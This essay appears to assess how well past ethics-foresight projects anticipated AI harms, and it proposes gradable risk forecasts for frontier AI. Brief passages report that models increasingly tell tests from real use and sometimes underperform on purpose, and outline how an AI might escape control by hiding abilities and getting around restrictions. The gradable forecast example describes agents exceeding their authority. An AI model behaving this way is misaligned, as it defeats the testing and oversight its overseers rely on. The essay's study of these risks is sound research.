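|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Fabricated images | Mechanism | Case | Mechanism for impersonation; images outside its scope | Case |
| 6. Fraud and cyberattack | Case | Mechanism | Case | Theme |
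| 7. False statements | Theme | Theme | Case | Mechanism |
| 8. Chatbots | Outside its scope | Mechanism for dependence | Case for self-harm; mechanism for misplaced trust | Case for dependence |
| 9. Work and data | Outside its scope | Mechanism for personal data; theme for creative work | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| 10. Workers | Outside its scope | Mechanism for lost jobs | Case for lost work; data labelling excluded | Case for lost work; data labelling not found |
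| 11. Energy and water | Outside its scope | Not graded | Mechanism | Mechanism for energy; water not found |
| 12. AI agents | Outside its scope | Theme | Excluded | Mechanism |

ETICA's published summaries matched four of the same eight harms at the mechanism level and none at the case level. SIENNA matched at least five at the mechanism level or better, and DeepMind and TechEthos each matched seven.

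### Concerns that persist

Some of these matches needed no foresight, because ethicists have raised the same general concerns about computers for decades. *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI* (Stahl, 2021) compared the older literature on computers with the newer literature on AI and found much continuity. In 1985 the editor of a special issue on computer ethics expected the central problem to be computers replacing people, especially in work that requires judgement. Other writers at the time worried about privacy, accuracy, property and computer crime. Earlier, Norbert Wiener had worried about machines that act independently of people, and Joseph Weizenbaum about the social uses of programs like his ELIZA.

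A forecaster who copied these concerns in 2018 would have had theme matches for six of the eight harms, all except fabricated images and energy use. This is another reason to give theme matches little weight. The newer literature adds problems specific to machine learning, such as the need for large datasets and the difficulty of explaining results.

Stahl concluded that ethicists should study whole systems of people, organisations and technology instead of one device at a time. This approach might have helped them notice the data labellers, who are invisible to anyone looking only at the finished product. It could also lead to lists even more general than ETICA's.

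### What reviewers of the methods measured

The scholars who reviewed these methods mostly asked whether people could use them. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, compared six families of methods, including ETICA's and Brey's, but did not test any method's forecasts against later events. They criticized ETICA's researchers for not checking their sources individually and for making recommendations too broad to act on. They also considered what each method would cost a company and whether it would reveal trade secrets. Facebook provided part of their funding.

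Prediction markets, one of the methods in their review, would make such a comparison easy, because people bet on whether something will happen by a given date and anyone can check the result. Google and Microsoft had used them to predict when products would launch, but Floridi and Strait found no record of anyone using one to predict the ethical effects of a technology.

Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, revised Brey's method after using it in TechEthos. They identified four weaknesses, none of them a failed forecast: the method treated foresight activities as optional, relied too much on experts, paid too little attention to different time horizons, and neglected benefits. They also wanted analysts to put uncertainty before likelihood. This may encourage a wider discussion, but forecasts are harder to prove wrong when analysts don't say what is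 likely.

Bhalla, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *An Ethical Framework for Emerging Technologies*, came closest to asking about accuracy. One of their eight criteria was how effective a method is and how its effectiveness could be measured. But they treated the adoption of Wright's method in a European guideline as evidence that it was effective. Adoption shows that people find a method usable, but it doesn't show that the method has ever produced a correct forecast.

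### Better methods or existing systems?

Most of the improvement since ETICA came from describing systems that already existed. In six of the nine case matches across the four lists, the harm had already occurred or a test had already shown the problem. The other three are the impostor on a video call and two matches on writers' lost work, one of which the TechEthos team took from DeepMind.

A comparison within one report supports this. Jansen and colleagues used the same method throughout, yet they described deepfakes in detail and largely missed fluent but unintended falsehoods. Chatbots that could answer questions on any subject were not yet common in 2019, when deepfakes already were.

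Adomaitis and colleagues were accurate about language models but not about the metaverse, the shared virtual world that Facebook had promoted when it renamed itself Meta in 2021. They feared that people without headsets would be shut out of jobs, but by the end of 2026 hardly any jobs required one. They also proposed a police force for virtual worlds, perhaps of "virtual samurais". The researchers used the same method for both technologies, but they could observe language models, while the metaverse was only something companies had promised.

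Method still made some difference. ETICA's sources had imagined satisfied users, whereas the 2018 report asked what a hostile user would do, and so foresaw the impostor on a video call. Asking that question takes little effort and does not require access to an advanced model. TechEthos's more elaborate techniques are harder to credit for its successes, since its interviews were about 2045 and none of the company material it studied concerned chatbots. Its best results came from reading work by people who had built or tested language models.

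## What the record implies for foresight about frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who try to anticipate its risks can test the technology while they write about it, which ETICA's researchers could not do. This was also the main advantage of the lists from 2018 to 2022. But today's forecasters still use very broad categories, consult few of the people who might be harmed, and seldom check their past predictions.

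### How people anticipate the risks now

The EU relies on the judgement of experts. In July 2025, independent specialists whom the European Commission had appointed finished a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, such as OpenAI's o3, as the specialists who led the drafting explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, companies must always assess four risks:

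- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation

They must also look for other serious risks, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and add safeguards until every risk is acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues, who rely on published research, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may choose the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the technology now changes within months.

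Developers start from the model. Before release, they test it for abilities such as finding flaws in software, and they ask "red teams" to attack it. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

Forecasting panels ask people for probabilities. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting specialists and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events in many fields.

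Scenario writers describe whole futures. The OECD wrote four for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considered all of them plausible. *AI 2027*, which a small American group published in April 2025, is a single detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. The group based it on trends in computing and on its own models of AI progress.

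| Method | Main source | Dependence on developers | Level of detail | Later grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Experts' judgement | Companies assess their own models | Four named risks, then broad headings | None known |
| Bengio and colleagues | Published research | Much evidence comes from companies | Mostly mechanisms, few dates | In general terms |
| Tests before release | The model | Very high | Specific abilities | Seldom against later harm |
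| Forecasting panels | Participants' judgement | Low | Numbers and dates | Possible once the date passes |
| *AI 2027* | Trends and the authors' models | Similar expectations | Numbers and dates | Yes, by the authors |

### Old weaknesses in the new methods

ETICA's researchers depended on documents by people promoting new technologies, and today's forecasters depend on developers for the evidence itself. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on every source published by a company or written mostly by company employees. Of the 12 language systems they list as examples, 11 have such a source. This is natural for product descriptions, but it means outsiders often learn about a model from the company that sells it. Companies usually don't reveal what data they used, and they have stronger models in-house than the ones outsiders can study. There is no established way to check, before release,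 a company's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Developers no longer imagine only satisfied users, and some warn of catastrophe. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics expect superintelligence to overcome every social obstacle. *AI 2027* arguably reflects the same expectation. A forecaster who thinks this way has little reason to study benefit offices or schools, where several of the twelve harms occurred.

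Broad categories are still common. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists the EU code's wider types of risk as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Like the headings on Brey's checklist, these are so broad that almost anything would count as a theme match. The four named risks are more specific, but they relate to only about four of the twelve harms: cyberattack, agents that exceed their instructions and, through manipulation, recommendation systems and chatbots. This limits what the code can warn about, but it is not a mistake, because the code was never meant to cover every use of AI.

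Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of their 2026 report partly because a United Nations scientific panel was to cover broader concerns, such as fairness and privacy. That panel issued a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Dividing the work is sensible, but both groups could miss a harm that begins in one field and ends in the other.

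Developers' tests are much more specific than anything ETICA produced. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But a test of what a model can do reveals little about who will use it and how. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which chatbots trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as confirming a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests hardly changed. The summer school participants worried about obsequious robots in 2010, a danger that such tests can still miss.

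Few of the people most likely to be harmed take part in foresight about frontier AI. About 30 civil society organisations reviewed the report by Bengio and colleagues, alongside 18 companies. Most of the 30 are research institutes and policy groups, and one is the trade association of India's software industry. None is a trade union or represents data labellers, artists or people on benefits. The EU code's drafters did better, at least in principle, by revising their text after comments from interested parties, as the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. But people who comment on a draft mostly discuss the risks already in it.

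Grading forecasts afterwards has improved most, thanks to *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026, comparing their numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. They had expected the best score on a programming test to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. They also published a spreadsheet of the results and admitted an error in one of their original graphs.

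Their overall figure depends partly on how they combined the results. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the pace for 2025 was 75%. They also graded their own predictions, and the numbers they graded covered technology and business, not harm to people. Even so, nobody has checked ETICA's work as thoroughly in fifteen years.

Bengio and colleagues checked their earlier work more loosely. They wrote that developments since the 2025 edition had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid progress it described, which is too general to score. One projection in the new edition is specific enough to score. If the trend continued, by 2027 AI would complete programming tasks that take a person several hours, and by 2030 tasks that take several days, with 80% success. In December 2026 the leading models often finish tasks that take a day or more, so the projection already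 looks too slow.

### Lazar's technological horizon

In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar proposes that ethicists keep their speculation about AI within a "technological horizon", the futures we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI and society. They would take a plausible extension of an existing system, hold society roughly constant, and ask which features of the system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

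Lazar's main example is AI agents, which might remain unreliable for years or might soon do anything a competent person can do with a computer. He doesn't need to know which. If capable agents arrive while a few large companies control the main online platforms, the agents will tend to give those companies more power. People could design against this hazard now, even though it may never arise.

He thinks this work is most useful when a technology is advancing fast, can spread soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and is still open to influence. He also rejects Nordmann's complaint that attention to the future distracts from the present, arguing that this is a question of fact that nobody can settle by assertion.

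Lazar's method can be tested on the harms that the European exercises missed around 2011. Fake sexual images and fraud with imitated voices both fell well within the exercises' time horizon. An ethicist using the method could have described both without predicting when they would occur or how likely they were.

Data labelling and water use were also within the horizon, but Lazar's question would probably not have led anyone to them. He asks what a system's new abilities will do once people use it, whereas these harms arise from building and running it, as does the taking of creative work for training. The method would need a second question, about what a system is made from and who supplies it.

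Fluent false statements are a more serious problem for horizon scanning, because in 2011 a machine that could write about any subject was not a plausible extension of anything in use. An ethicist could have reasoned that people would believe a machine that wrote fluently without knowing what was true, but would have had to exclude the idea as too speculative. Lazar himself recalls that in mid-2022 many people thought command of language would require AI with general, human-like intelligence, so they would have placed ChatGPT beyond the horizon a few months before it appeared.

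The method would therefore have helped with some of the misses, though anyone who applies it to 2011 today already knows which extensions were plausible. Its weak point is deciding where the horizon lies. Lazar thinks even "transformative" AI, which would rapidly change every part of society, is probably within it. He expects such AI to resemble today's systems, come from the same companies and arrive in a broadly similar world. But he accepts that if it changes everything at once, assuming that society stays the same becomes the bigger mistake.

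### Can moderate harms teach anything about catastrophes?

All twelve harms have happened, and society has survived them. Someone who worries about an engineered pandemic, or about AI that nobody can switch off, could fairly say that this record is irrelevant to those risks. Such a catastrophe may happen once or never, so there are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. A forecaster who gives it a 5% chance isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, and if it does happen, there may be no second chance to prevent it. A reader who learned to distrust speculation from ETICA's discussion of brain implants might ignore a correct warning about such a catastrophe.

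The objection is correct about probabilities. The record of 2009 to 2014 cannot show whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten thousand, and the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 does not make the warnings false alarms.

It is less convincing about methods. A catastrophe would probably require several earlier steps, some of which people can watch for on a smaller scale. To escape human control, for example, an AI system might have to recognise when it was being tested, hide what it could do and get around restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments. The break-in at Hugging Face is another example of such a step. Forecasters can attach dates and numbers to these steps. If they keep getting them wrong, we have less reason to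 trust their estimate of the catastrophe itself.

The record also gives some support to thinking about extreme cases, since Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky did better on AI agents than any of the European exercises. But their success in predicting the early steps is only modest evidence about the last one. For biological weapons, there are fewer small incidents to observe, and much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and tests of the information models can provide.

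### Defences that need less prediction

Kapoor and colleagues would depend less on foresight. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the newer essay, all three call for a broad set of defences and describe resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected.

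A resilient organisation doesn't need to predict which attack will come. If a company confirms every large transfer by calling a known number, it has some protection against a fake email, a cloned voice or a video call with impostors like the one that deceived Arup's employee. A quick, independent appeal would have helped the Dutch parents whether the error came from a learning algorithm, simple arithmetic or an official.

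Cryptography illustrates both the strength and the limits of this approach. As news of the weaknesses emerged in December 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned that AI would "gain new capabilities in ways you were not considering in advance" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*). Replacement standards were ready, although they had been designed for a different threat, quantum computers. But that work began only because someone foresaw the quantum threat, and many organisations had still not switched to the new standards.

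Resilience also takes time to build, and Lazar doubts there will always be enough time. He notes that by 2010, research on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months of being presented at a conference. Kapoor and colleagues could be right that institutions adapt slowly, and Lazar could also be right that products spread quickly. Much of the harm would then come after a product had spread but before institutions had adapted to it. For the worst risks, prevention still has to come first, because some catastrophes would destroy a society's ability to recover.

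### What AI forecasters can and cannot do

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting. In the summer of 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus compared ten of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was a statistical tie, since a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every program in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a separate test.

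These contests don't show that AI could now do ETICA's job, because they start with a list of questions that someone else has written. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events that would be settled by May. Each had a deadline and a way to determine the answer, so the forecaster only had to supply a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that even a perfect score means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so the results mainly show who is better on a given set of questions.

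Horizon scanners have to work out which questions to ask. The PRACTIS experts predicted the date of advanced AI very well, but nobody asked them whether a teenager might come to depend on a chatbot, and a perfect forecaster answering the same survey would not have raised it either. Horizon scanning also covers a longer time span, and nobody can learn much about forecasts for 2040 from questions that are settled within five months.

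AI could help by listing thousands of possible harms for people who know schools, courts or benefit offices to sort. Human or AI forecasters could then assign probabilities to the ones worth tracking. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would find harms that an ordinary panel misses.

### A risk statement that someone could grade in 2031

Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents "pose heightened risks because they act autonomously", which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm. This is true and useful as an explanation, but it can't be proved wrong as a forecast because it specifies no date, victim or amount of harm. In 2031, a generous reader could count almost any accident involving an agent as confirming it.

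A version that someone could grade might read:

> By 31 December 2030, an AI agent working for a company or public body in the EU will exceed a written limit on its authority in order to finish a task. As a result, at least 1,000 customers or benefit claimants will lose money or a service they were entitled to. A court, a regulator, an official inquiry or the organisation itself will confirm this by 30 June 2031. The probability is 70% if, on 1 January 2029, EU law still allows agents to make payments and stop benefits without human approval, and 40% if it does not.

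The percentages are invented for the example. The first sentence states the mechanism and the second names the people affected, so a correct forecast would be a case match. The two probabilities follow Lazar's advice to reason conditionally. They also partly address the problem of warnings that prevent the harm they describe. If lawmakers heed the warning and require human approval, the grader uses the 40%, and the forecaster can't claim afterwards that the law explains the whole result.

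The grader can score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. One result could be luck, so the forecaster would need to make at least a few dozen such statements, preferably about different harms.

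The forecaster should also decide in advance what would count as nearly right. For example, an agent that exceeded its limits to finish a task but harmed only 200 people could count as a mechanism match. Before settling the wording, the forecaster would benefit from asking people who advise benefit claimants which losses hurt most and which never reach court. Someone other than the forecaster should grade the forecast in July 2031, and the budget should include the grader's fee from the start.
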